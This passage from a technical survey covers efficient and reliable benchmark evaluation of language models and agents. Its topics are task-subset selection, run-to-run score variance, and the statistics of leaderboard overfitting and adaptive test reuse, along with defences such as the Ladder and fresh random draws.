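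Hofmann and colleagues therefore used two measures instead of the error in the full score. Using checkpoints from six training runs, they checked whether a model's ability on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark for the same skill. They also measured how much the results jumped from one checkpoint to the next, relative to the overall improvement. Lower is better for both measures.

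| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 100 items | Variation, 10 items | Variation, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

With 100 items, most of the improvement in rank came from using estimated ability instead of a plain average. Adaptive selection accounted for most of the smoothing in the training curves. It also let the evaluator stop once the ability estimate was precise enough, which took about 20 items early in one training run and more than 80 midway through.

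Early and late checkpoints may answer entirely different questions, so an evaluator can't compare their raw scores. Their abilities are comparable only if the fitted item parameters are right for both. For a model stronger than all the earlier ones, the method soon reaches items that none of those models solved, and their answers can't show which of these items are harder. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the parameters regularly with newer models. After a refit, the evaluator has to recompute the older models' abilities before comparing them with those of new models.

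## Suites of few, long and noisy agent tasks

The methods described so far work best with thousands of cheap questions and hundreds of earlier models. Suites for agents usually have neither. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcomes*, collected public results for five of them:

| Suite | Tasks | Agents with results |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL (tool calls) | 800 | 109 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | 36 |
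| APEX-Agents (professional work) | 480 | 26 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 114 | 18 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 89 | 73 |

One run of Claude Opus 4.8 on APEX-Agents costs about $10,900, so a good subset would save more money here than almost anywhere else. But Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 random tasks to estimate one agent's score to within 10 points, and two of the five suites don't have that many. Even with the normal approximation, 30 random tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 give an error of about ±15 points for an agent that passes half of them.

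An agent may also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so even the full suite's score varies between runs.

### How much scores change between identical runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified. They ran 12 configurations ten times each, combining three models, two temperature settings and two scaffolds. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Each configuration's best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than its worst. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, because rounding and batching on the servers still change the output. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

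An agent's overall score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks are not. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one mid-range coding agent gave overall scores with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 scenarios had a mix of passes and failures across the runs. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks changed between pass and fail across two identical runs at temperature zero.

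Some newer agents score more consistently. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, and 48 tasks got the same score every time. The agent failed the other two tasks in the same run. With only 50 tasks, those two failures were enough to lower that run's score to 87.6%, compared with 91.6% for the other four runs.

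### What a subset approximates when scores are random

A coreset approximates a sum of fixed numbers. If an agent passes a task 40% of the time, its entry in the response vector is 1 on some runs and 0 on others, so there is no single vector to approximate. The natural replacement for each entry is p(m, i), the probability that agent m passes task i under stated conditions. The target is then the average of these probabilities over the suite. A coreset is still well defined for vectors of these probabilities, but an evaluator observes only passes and failures.

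*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* specifies the runs in advance, for example 880 tasks with five random seeds each, and defines the full score as the average over those 4,400 outcomes. This gives a fixed response vector, but the guarantee covers only those runs.

An evaluator who cares about reliability needs a subset that preserves a different score, such as the share of tasks an agent passes on every attempt. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment passed 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. A subset that preserves the single-attempt rate may distort the all-five rate. Suppose an agent passes most tasks in a suite half the time, always passes a few, and always fails equally many. A subset made up of only the tasks it always passes or always fails has the same average pass rate as the full suite, 50%. But the agent passes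 all five attempts on half the tasks in that subset, compared with about 3% of the half-the-time tasks that make up most of the suite.

Now suppose an evaluator draws n of the N tasks at random, runs each T times and averages the results. The variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) · (N − n)/(N − 1) + v/(n · T),

where σ² is the variance of the pass probabilities across tasks and v is the average of p(1 − p). The first term comes from the choice of tasks and disappears when the subset is the whole suite. The second comes from run-to-run variation and depends only on n · T, the total number of runs.

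A coreset can remove the error that comes from selecting tasks, but not the noise between runs. If the score from one pass over 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the score from one pass over a perfect coreset of 50 equally weighted tasks has a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, unless results on the chosen tasks happen to vary less than on the rest. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of the suite, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Nine runs are 4,500 task attempts, and the perfect 50-task subset would require the same total, with 90 attempts at each task.

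### More tasks or more repeats

In an invented example, a suite has 200 tasks and an agent's expected score F is 60%, with σ² = 0.16 and v = 0.08. These two variances always add up to F(1 − F), which is 0.24 here. The evaluator can make 120 runs. The table gives standard deviations in points, and the total is the square root of the sum of the two sources' squared standard deviations.

| Tasks | Runs of each | From the choice of tasks | From run-to-run variation | Total |
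|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 2 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 24 | 5 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 8.1 |

Repeating tasks here only makes the estimate worse. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use a version of the formula for large suites to reach the same conclusion, that evaluators should add repeats only after they have used every task. In an agent suite, the tasks can run out early. With 200 runs, this evaluator could run every task once, and the estimate would have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, all of it from run-to-run variation.

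One reason to repeat tasks sooner is cost. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if preparing a task costs c times as much as running it, the most precise design for a large pool of tasks uses about √(c · v/σ²) runs of each. In the example, two runs per task is best when c is 8.

The other reason is that the evaluator can't tell how precise the estimate is from a single run of each task. After one pass over the 200 tasks, the evaluator knows only that v is at most 0.24, which allows a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points when the true value is 2.0. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* proves that this matters even for a perfectly consistent agent. With one run per task, a valid interval for M tasks shrinks only like 1/√M, but if the evaluator repeats a fixed share of the tasks and finds no disagreements, the interval can shrink like 1/M.

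The share of variance that comes from repeated runs differs greatly between suites. On 99 single-answer programming problems, Zhou and colleagues found that models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For a typical model, v was about a quarter of the total σ² + v. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of research questions that need tools. On the hardest level, run-to-run variation made up about 70% of the variance for GPT-4o and 37% for GPT-5.

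### Choosing tasks from a handful of agents

With so few agents, selecting tasks by their past results is risky. Aggarwal and colleagues tried it on 295 OSWorld tasks, using results from nine agents. They describe each task by 18 numbers: every agent's partial credit and whether it fully completed the task. If D is the average distance between two tasks' lists of numbers, their method looks for the subset with the smallest value of

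2 · D(subset, suite) − D(subset, subset) − D(suite, suite).

This is the energy distance, which is zero when the subset has the same mix of tasks as the suite. The first term favours tasks that resemble many others, and the second discourages near-duplicates. The method improves 100 starting subsets by swapping one task at a time, keeps the best, and estimates the full score by a plain average.

The method was tested by leaving out each of the nine agents in turn, choosing 32 tasks using the other eight, and comparing the left-out agent's subset score with its full score. The table gives the average errors in points.

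| Method | Partial credit | Full completion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.88 | 6.01 | 5.95 |
| Random within difficulty strata | 5.05 | 5.11 | 5.08 |
| Inspired by item response theory | 7.94 | 8.21 | 8.08 |
| Energy distance | 4.50 | 4.34 | 4.42 |

The method inspired by item response theory, which fits one ability per agent, did worse than a random draw. Energy distance did best, but it beat simple stratification by difficulty by only two thirds of a point across nine agents.

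Its accuracy also varies erratically with the number of tasks. For partial credit, the error was 4.36 points with 49 tasks, 2.16 with 50 and 4.21 with 51. Aggarwal and colleagues adopted 50 tasks because subsets of all three sizes ranked the agents well, and they compare the 2.16 with 4.02 for stratified random draws. That advantage disappears with one task more or fewer. They then chose the published 50 tasks using all nine agents, so the 2.16 was measured on nine similar subsets and not on the published one. On OSWorld2, a harder suite of 63 tasks, the same ranking rule removed only 11.

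A selection method can easily overfit, as a further experiment shows. Aggarwal and colleagues gave a coding agent six models' results on 107 OSWorld2 tasks and let it invent methods for choosing 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, the error on the models it could use for validation fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) had more data for its 350 software repairs, which cover eight groups of programming languages. It tested 21 combinations of harness and model and averaged each one's results over three runs. Its Lite subset has 80 tasks, ten per language group, spread over four levels of difficulty. Within these quotas, a search picked tasks on which the combinations' scores and ranking matched those on the full suite, and a separate filter kept the average cost per task close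 to the full suite's. Running the subset costs about a quarter as much as running all 350 tasks.

On the 21 combinations used to choose the tasks, the average gap between the two scores was 0.81 points. Six other combinations, five with new models and one with a new harness, are better evidence because they were not used to choose the tasks. The largest gap among them was 1.70 points, and the subset ranked all six correctly.

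This agreement is closer than even a perfect subset should usually achieve, because the Lite scores came from separate runs. The steadiest comparable agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' data passed 63.5% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs of 500 tasks. With that much variation, the gap between one run of 80 perfectly chosen tasks and one run of all 350 would have a standard deviation of 3 points, and six gaps would all stay within 1.7 points less than 1% of the time. Either these agents are much more consistent than that one, or the close agreement is partly luck.

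### Comparing agents and checking new versions

Evaluators who only want to know which of two agents is better may need fewer tasks, but how many fewer depends on the benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed past evaluations as if they had stopped early. A share of the tasks counted as enough if it gave the wrong winner at most 5% of the time in either direction, left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided, and covered every group of tasks. On AppWorld, a test of using everyday apps, 15% of the tasks was enough. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and for the smaller SWE-bench Lite even 95% fell short, because too many comparisons between agents with close scores remained undecided. The replay treats recorded results as fixed, but a second run of the full suite might reverse some of those close decisions.

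The scaffold makes prediction harder too. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6-flash passed 38.5% of their tasks with one harness and 62.8% with another. A query in the coreset sense is therefore a model together with its scaffold, and a query class that covers only one scaffold gives little information about others. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds and found that score predictions became less accurate on new scaffolds and later agents, while predicted rankings stayed reliable. Keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still ranked agents well, but the average on those tasks is not an estimate of the full score.

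A developer testing successive versions of one agent has a narrower class of queries, and so more reason to rely on past results. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects tasks using the agent's trajectories, the step-by-step records of its earlier attempts. The method groups tasks by whether the agent passed them, removes words that give away the outcome, turns each record into an embedding, and picks the tasks closest to the centre of each group. The paper tests this on 58 runs with 31,779 trajectories, covering reruns of an unchanged agent, changes of model or settings, and changes of framework. Tasks chosen from earlier runs had to predict the results of later runs, as they would in practice.

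With 5% or 10% of the tasks, the fixed subset had an average error 3% to 11% lower than the best simple method, which draws tasks at random within groups that had similar past outcomes. The main benefit of a fixed subset is that it avoids unlucky draws. Its worst error was 38% to 46% lower than that of a draw at the bad end of the random method's range. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from using past outcomes, which alone reduced the median error of random sampling by 31% to 51%. The median error for a 10% subset was just under 5%, so the method could catch a serious regression but not a two-point drop.

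DualViewEval, a method by Guo and colleagues, uses data on how agents work as well as whether they succeed. It records six features of each attempt, such as the number of steps, the share of failed tool calls and how often the agent checks its own work. It selects tasks and fits a regression at the same time. With 20 tasks from APEX-Agents or BFCL, its average error was 14.5% to 28.2% lower than the best competing method's. It was tested on a random fifth of the agents rather than on the strongest ones, which for τ²-Bench means about four agents.

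### Predicting scores without finishing the tasks

Two other methods save money without choosing a subset of the agent tasks. One is *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), which predicts a model's agent score from about 100 ordinary questions that test skills such as reasoning, coding and following instructions. It picks the questions from 19 benchmarks and fits a regression from the answers to the agent score. Most of these questions cost less than two cents each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a SWE-bench Verified task costs about $1.19. In a test on four agent benchmarks and 14 models, leaving out one model at a time, PACE had an average error under 4 points and ordered about 85% of pairs of models correctly, for less than 1% of the cost of the full evaluation.

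PACE chooses some of the questions by multiplying each one's leverage score by how well it tracks the agent score. But it keeps the highest-ranked questions instead of sampling and reweighting them, so the guarantee for leverage-score sampling doesn't apply.

No coreset guarantee could apply to PACE. A coreset's estimate consists of terms from the sum it approximates and becomes exact when the subset grows to the whole suite, whereas PACE includes no terms from the agent suite. Two models could give the same answers to every ordinary question while one passes all the agent tasks and the other passes none, and adding more ordinary questions would not rule this out. In practice, Qwen 3.6-flash gives the same answers to PACE's questions whichever harness a developer later puts around it, so a single prediction of its agent score must be off by at least 12 points for one of the two harnesses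 in Zheng and colleagues' comparison.

EarlyEval, a method by Shi and colleagues, starts every task but stops some runs early. In one software repair, an agent made its only edit, which was correct, at step 23, then spent 22 more steps testing it. EarlyEval trains two classifiers on other agents' trajectories, one to predict success and one to predict failure. It stops a run as soon as either classifier's prediction is confident enough, and records that prediction as the score. On SWE-bench Verified, tested on agents left out of the training data, it stopped about 35% of runs and predicted 95% of their outcomes correctly. This saved 26% of the steps and changed agents' scores by 1.1 points on average. On two other suites, it saved 13% to 25% of the steps, with average score changes of up to about two points.

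EarlyEval includes every task in the sum, but some of the terms are predictions. A coreset theorem limits the error from leaving terms out and assumes that the remaining terms are correct. EarlyEval's error is the number of false successes minus the number of false failures, divided by the number of tasks. If it stops 175 of 500 runs early and predicts 5% of those wrongly, it makes about nine mistakes. These shift the score by about 1.75 points if they all go the same way and hardly at all if they cancel. How much they cancel depends on how closely the new agent behaves like the old ones.

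An evaluator could restore a guarantee for one agent at a time by letting a random share of the stopped runs finish and correcting the total with them, as FAQ corrects its predictions. If a tenth of them finish, each mistake found counts ten times, and the correction has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, as large as the bias it removes. If half of them finish, the standard deviation falls to 0.6 points, but about half of the savings disappear.

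## When developers tune models against the subset

Developers use benchmark subsets to report scores and to decide which checkpoint to keep, which training data to add and which version to release. The next model then depends on how earlier ones scored on the subset, so a guarantee that assumes models are independent of the subset may fail.

### Which guarantees survive

A uniform guarantee holds even if the subset is public and a developer picks a model from the class after seeing it. In the eight-item example, as long as a new model gets the same score on every item within each of the three groups, its developer can raise the subset score only by raising the full score.

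Training on the subset can raise the subset score much more than the full score. Suppose a model solves 60% of a suite of 1,000 items, including 60 of the 100 items in a public subset, and its developer then teaches it the answers to all 100. The subset score rises to 100%, but the full score rises only to 64%. A model that solves the entire suite gives the same answers on the subset, so any estimate based on those answers must be the same for both models. Their full scores differ by 36 points, so the estimate is off by at least 18 points for one of them. If, for every possible set of 100 items, the class includes a model that has memorized that set, every subset of that size has this problem.

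A per-model guarantee fails more easily. Once a developer has used the subset scores to choose a model, that model's answers depend on which questions were drawn, so the error bar is no longer valid, even if nobody at the company has seen any of the questions.

### Picking the best of many variants

Suppose a developer has 25 variants of a model. Each solves 50% of a very large suite, and their successes on any item are independent. The developer scores them all on the same 100 random items and keeps the best. Each variant's subset score has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest of 25 such scores is on average almost two standard deviations above the mean. The best variant scores about 60% on the subset, which is 10 points too high. With 10,000 random items, its score would be only about 1 point too high.

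Variants of one model usually succeed and fail on the same items. If ρ is the correlation between two variants' scores over the items, the winner's expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because luck that all the variants share doesn't help any of them win. Two variants that each solve half the items and agree on 95% of them have a correlation of 0.9. The table gives the winner's expected gain in points.

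| Variants tested | 100 items, independent variants | 100 items, variants agree on 95% | 10,000 items, independent variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 9.8 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

When the variants' full scores differ, picking the variant that scores best on the subset also tends to improve the full score. Suppose the full scores of 25 variants have a standard deviation of 2 points, and their sampling errors are independent. On 100 items, the winner scores 10.6 points above the average variant, but its full score is only 1.5 points above average. On 10,000 items, those gaps are 4.1 and 3.8 points.

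If all the variants exist before the subset is drawn, the finite-list bound covers every variant, including the winner. For 25 variants, 1,382 random items are enough to keep every estimate within 5 points with 95% confidence. But an evaluator can use this bound only if the developer reveals how many variants it tried.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors write a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It has no fixed suite, but its ratings come from a limited number of votes, so a company can gain in the same way from picking the best of many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the operators let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in a single month before releasing Llama 4. The researchers found no private variants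 from academic laboratories.

They submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B to measure the effect of chance alone. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. That gap isn't surprising, because each rating had an error bar of about 20 points either way, but a company that could hide the lower rating would have gained four places without improving its model. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and that gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

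The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They contacted the operators in November 2024 about how often different models appeared in votes. The next month, the operators published a policy committing them to a consistent sampling rate across models. Singh and colleagues report that disparities continued. They want the operators to publish the scores of all tested variants permanently and to limit how many a company can test at once, for example to three. That limit would be less effective if a company could keep submitting new batches.

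### Repeated scores from a hidden subset

A developer can also build each new model in response to the scores of earlier ones. Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies directly, because the new model depends on the hidden items through those scores. Adaptive data analysis is the study of this kind of problem, where someone repeatedly chooses new questions to ask of the same data after seeing earlier answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) is an early paper in the field.

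The finite-list bound can still be used if we list every model that the developer might submit. Suppose an evaluator draws n items at random, keeps them secret, and responds to each submission with one of b possible results. The developer follows some rule for choosing the next model from the results so far. The first model is fixed before the draw. Its b possible results lead to at most b second models, those lead to at most b² third models, and so on. After k rounds there are at most b^k possible final models. The draw determines which of them the developer reaches, but it doesn't change the list. Setting K = b^k in the finite-list bound gives

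n ≥ (k · ln b + ln(2/δ))/(2ε²).

A theorem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) states the same idea more generally. If each possible outcome of an analysis has at most a probability β of being misleading, then the probability that the actual outcome is misleading is at most β times the number of possible outcomes. The bound holds for any strategy, even a randomized one, as long as its random choices don't depend on the hidden items.

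For 100 rounds, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula gives these subset sizes:

| Feedback in each round | Possible results | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of items solved | n + 1 | 249,000 |
| Score in whole percentage points | 101 | 93,000 |
| Score to the nearest 5 points | 21 | 61,600 |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 14,600 |

A single model fixed before the draw needs only 738 items. The sizes in the table cover the final model. Covering every model submitted along the way takes at most about 140 more items.

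These numbers are large, but a simple attack shows that the danger is real. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. A developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 lists of random answers, reverses every answer in any list that scores below 50%, and then takes a majority vote of the 100 lists on each question. The result scores about 60% on the hidden questions and 50% on any others. With 1,000 lists, the score on the hidden questions rises to about 79%. The developer only needs to know whether each list scored above or below half. For 100 rounds of such feedback on 1,000 questions, the formula allows an error of 19 points, about twice what the attack produces.

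Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that under ordinary score reporting, the error can grow in proportion to √k, where k is the number of submissions. An evaluator can slow this growth by adding carefully chosen random noise to the scores, so that no single hidden item much affects what the developer sees. The number of items needed for a given accuracy then grows like √k instead of k. Allouah and Duchi (2026) report in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that, at a fixed accuracy, no method that must score every submission accurately can do better in the worst case.

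### Publishing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt avoid this limit by promising less. A leaderboard mainly needs to show the best score so far, so their mechanism, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the old record:

1. Calculate the new submission's error rate on the hidden items.
2. If it is lower than the published record by more than a fixed step η, publish it, rounded to a multiple of η.
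3. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

Because error rates lie between 0 and 1, the record can fall only about 1/η times. A list of the rounds in which it fell, with the new values, contains everything the developer has learned. There are at most (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) such lists, so the required number of items grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions k.

By this count, a test set needs about 288,000 items for 100 submissions and 554,000 for a million, with a step of 2 points and another 3 points allowed for sampling error. The earlier formula, with scores reported in whole points, gives a smaller number for 100 submissions, 93,000, but 923 million for a million. The Ladder's proof is therefore useful mainly for leaderboards with very many submissions and very large test sets.

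The Ladder worked well at a more practical scale in Blum and Hardt's experiments. An attack designed to inflate scores soon made an ordinary leaderboard inaccurate but biased the Ladder only slightly. On real submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, the Ladder produced almost the same leaderboard as the usual method.

A developer can't use the Ladder to check whether the latest change made a model worse, because a submission that fails to beat the record gets no score of its own. The protection also weakens if one developer uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with M accounts, on the order of M/ε³ items, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to keep the error within ε.

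### Several scores at once

Most suites report separate scores for skills such as coding and mathematics, and users may weight these differently. Allouah and Duchi study a leaderboard that must report the best score so far under any weighting of d criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test size still grows only as log k. But it also grows exponentially with d, and once d is a sufficiently large multiple of log k, it reaches the √k required in the general problem.

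The reason is that many models can become the best one after another. Suppose three models' error rates on two criteria are 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. The second model beats the first if both criteria count equally, and the third beats both others if only the second criterion counts. The developer gets another score with each new winner. With many criteria, the number of models that can win in turn by a fixed margin grows exponentially. Publishing only the winner's name doesn't solve the problem, because the worst-case penalty still reaches √k. Restricting the weightings helps more. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the number of possible winners grows only in proportion to d.

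Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four real benchmarks. They picked two language models with different strengths and created thousands of routers, each with a random rule for choosing which model answered each question. They scored the routers on one set of questions, kept the rules that scored well, and combined them by majority vote into a final router. They then tested the final router on a separate set of questions to measure how much of the apparent improvement was real.

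They compared two kinds of feedback. Single-score feedback revealed a router's average score only when it set a new record. Multi-score feedback revealed a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The gap for each attack is the largest difference during the attack between the published best score and the best score on the separate questions. The table shows the 90th percentile of these gaps. A false winner is a final router that ranked first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the separate ones.

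| Benchmark | Gap, single score | Gap, multiple scores | False winners, single score | False winners, multiple scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

No final router ranked first on the separate questions in any trial. Requiring a minimum improvement before publishing anything reduced false winners. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin cut them to 8% with a single score and 67% with multiple scores. However, large margins can hide real improvements.

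The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, all designed to exploit the feedback. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often ordinary model development has the same problem.

### Evidence from ordinary reuse

Studies of ordinary development have found much less overfitting than these attacks produce. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy changed on the new images, but the models' ranking stayed nearly the same, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). The same year, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private test scores in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though participants had submitted repeatedly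 to the public test.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at automated searches for the best training settings, which repeatedly score candidates on the same validation data. About 40% of the searches showed some sign of tuning too closely to that data, which is less reassuring than the competition results.

Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse does so little harm partly because researchers mostly respond to convincing improvements over the previous best, and so behave roughly as if they were using the Ladder. Another possible reason is that the models resemble one another, as the title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) indicates. In the calculation for 25 variants, 95% agreement reduces the winner's gain by about two thirds.

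Small subsets may be less safe to tune against than full test sets. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that test sets in machine learning typically have at least 10,000 examples. A subset of 100 items has ten times the sampling error of a test set of 10,000, so chance can inflate the best model's score much more.

Some small hidden tests are used heavily. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) cites the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition whose organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If 10,000 independent systems could each solve half of all such tasks, the luckiest would have scored about 69%. Real entries are related and differ in quality, so luck probably raised the top score by less than this.

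### Questions added in response to models

Publishers sometimes add questions after seeing how models performed. Research on streaming algorithms covers a version of this problem in which items arrive one at a time, an algorithm keeps a small sample, and an adversary chooses each new item after seeing the current sample. Ordinary feedback can also make new items depend on the sample, even if nobody is malicious.

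*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) shows how such an adversary can defeat random sampling. In benchmark terms, suppose an evaluator keeps each new question with 10% probability. The adversary makes each new question harder than every question kept so far and easier than every question rejected so far. In the end, every question in the sample is easier than every question outside it. A model that solves only the easiest tenth of the suite then scores about 10% on the suite and 100% on the sample.

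This attack needs an extremely fine scale of difficulty, because in its simplest form each question halves the remaining range. If the number of possible queries is limited, a larger random sample prevents the attack. For a list of K models fixed in advance, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's theorem for a sample of fixed size requires

n ≥ 2 · ln(2K/δ)/ε².

This is four times the finite-list bound. For 100 models, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, it gives about 6,600 items instead of 1,659. With an adversary, the sample size has to depend on the logarithm of the number of queries. Otherwise it can depend on the VC dimension of the class, which may be small even if the class is huge.

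*Adversarial Robustness of Streaming Algorithms through Importance Sampling* (Braverman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2021) extends this work to unequal probabilities. An adversary can influence how likely the algorithm is to keep an item, but not the outcome of a random choice the algorithm makes after the item arrives. The paper also shows that merge and reduce, a standard way of building coresets for growing data, remains valid. The algorithm waits until a batch of items is complete, builds a coreset for it with new random draws, and later merges coresets in pairs and shrinks the result. The publisher of a growing suite could similarly choose a subset from each batch of questions after the batch is final.

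When an algorithm must decide on each item as it arrives, their proof could require far larger samples than a stream without an adversary would. Kenneth-Mordoch and Sapir (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Online Importance Sampling*, removed this increase for estimating a single sum, which could be one model's number of errors on a benchmark. Estimating many related sums at once still requires larger samples. To preserve the lengths of all vectors in a d-dimensional space, their algorithm stores about d times as many items as the best known algorithm for data without an adversary.

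None of these theorems covers a developer who tunes a model against the subset. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a game in which the query function is fixed before the first round and an adversary then chooses the data. For a benchmark, the adversary would be writing questions for fixed models, which is the reverse of tuning, where the developer chooses the model after the questions are fixed. The monograph shows that the sensitivity-sampling theorem holds for data chosen by an adversary, but the resulting coreset still covers only queries in its class. A model that has memorized the subset may lie outside that class, even if the evaluator drew the items securely.

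### Defences

Drawing new items for each test restores the per-model guarantee, because each model is fixed before its items are drawn, whatever the developer learned from earlier scores. For 95% confidence that the scores of 100 successive models are all within 5 points of their full scores, the evaluator needs 1,659 random items per model. A single hidden subset, reused for every model with scores reported in whole points, would need 93,000 items. The new draws may overlap, and the suite may be public, because the full score also includes items the developer has already seen. To compare several finished models, the evaluator can give them all the same new draw.

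Developers can't train on a hidden subset while its items stay secret, but a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question an evaluator sends. Singh and colleagues say that such companies can collect all the Chatbot Arena prompts sent to their models. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Evaluators can reduce this risk by replacing hidden subsets regularly. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of testing, using the old set only for development.

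Less detailed feedback also reduces the number of items the subset needs, but limiting the number of rounds can reduce it more. For 100 rounds, rounding scores to the nearest 5 points only lowers the requirement from 93,000 items to 61,600. Ten rounds of whole-point scores require about 10,000 items, which is fewer than 100 rounds of pass-or-fail results require.

Periodic full runs show whether the subset score has drifted from the full score. A developer with 100 checkpoints and a suite of 10,000 items could score every checkpoint on 100 items and then run the chosen one on the whole suite. This takes about 20,000 answers instead of a million. The subset may still lead the developer to the wrong checkpoint, but the reported full score will be correct.

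Between full runs, developers can do a smaller check by testing the chosen model on random items from outside the subset. If the best of 25 variants scores 60% on the subset but solves only 50% of the full suite, its score on 400 other items will typically be within 2.5 points of 50%, which is close enough to reveal the gap. As few as 50 other items can be enough to detect memorization of the subset.

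Evaluators can't detect that a model has trained on the whole suite by running the full suite or drawing new subsets from it. The model's full score is high, and an accurate subset will reproduce it. To find out whether the model can solve similar problems it hasn't seen, evaluators need to write new questions, much as Recht and colleagues collected new images for ImageNet.
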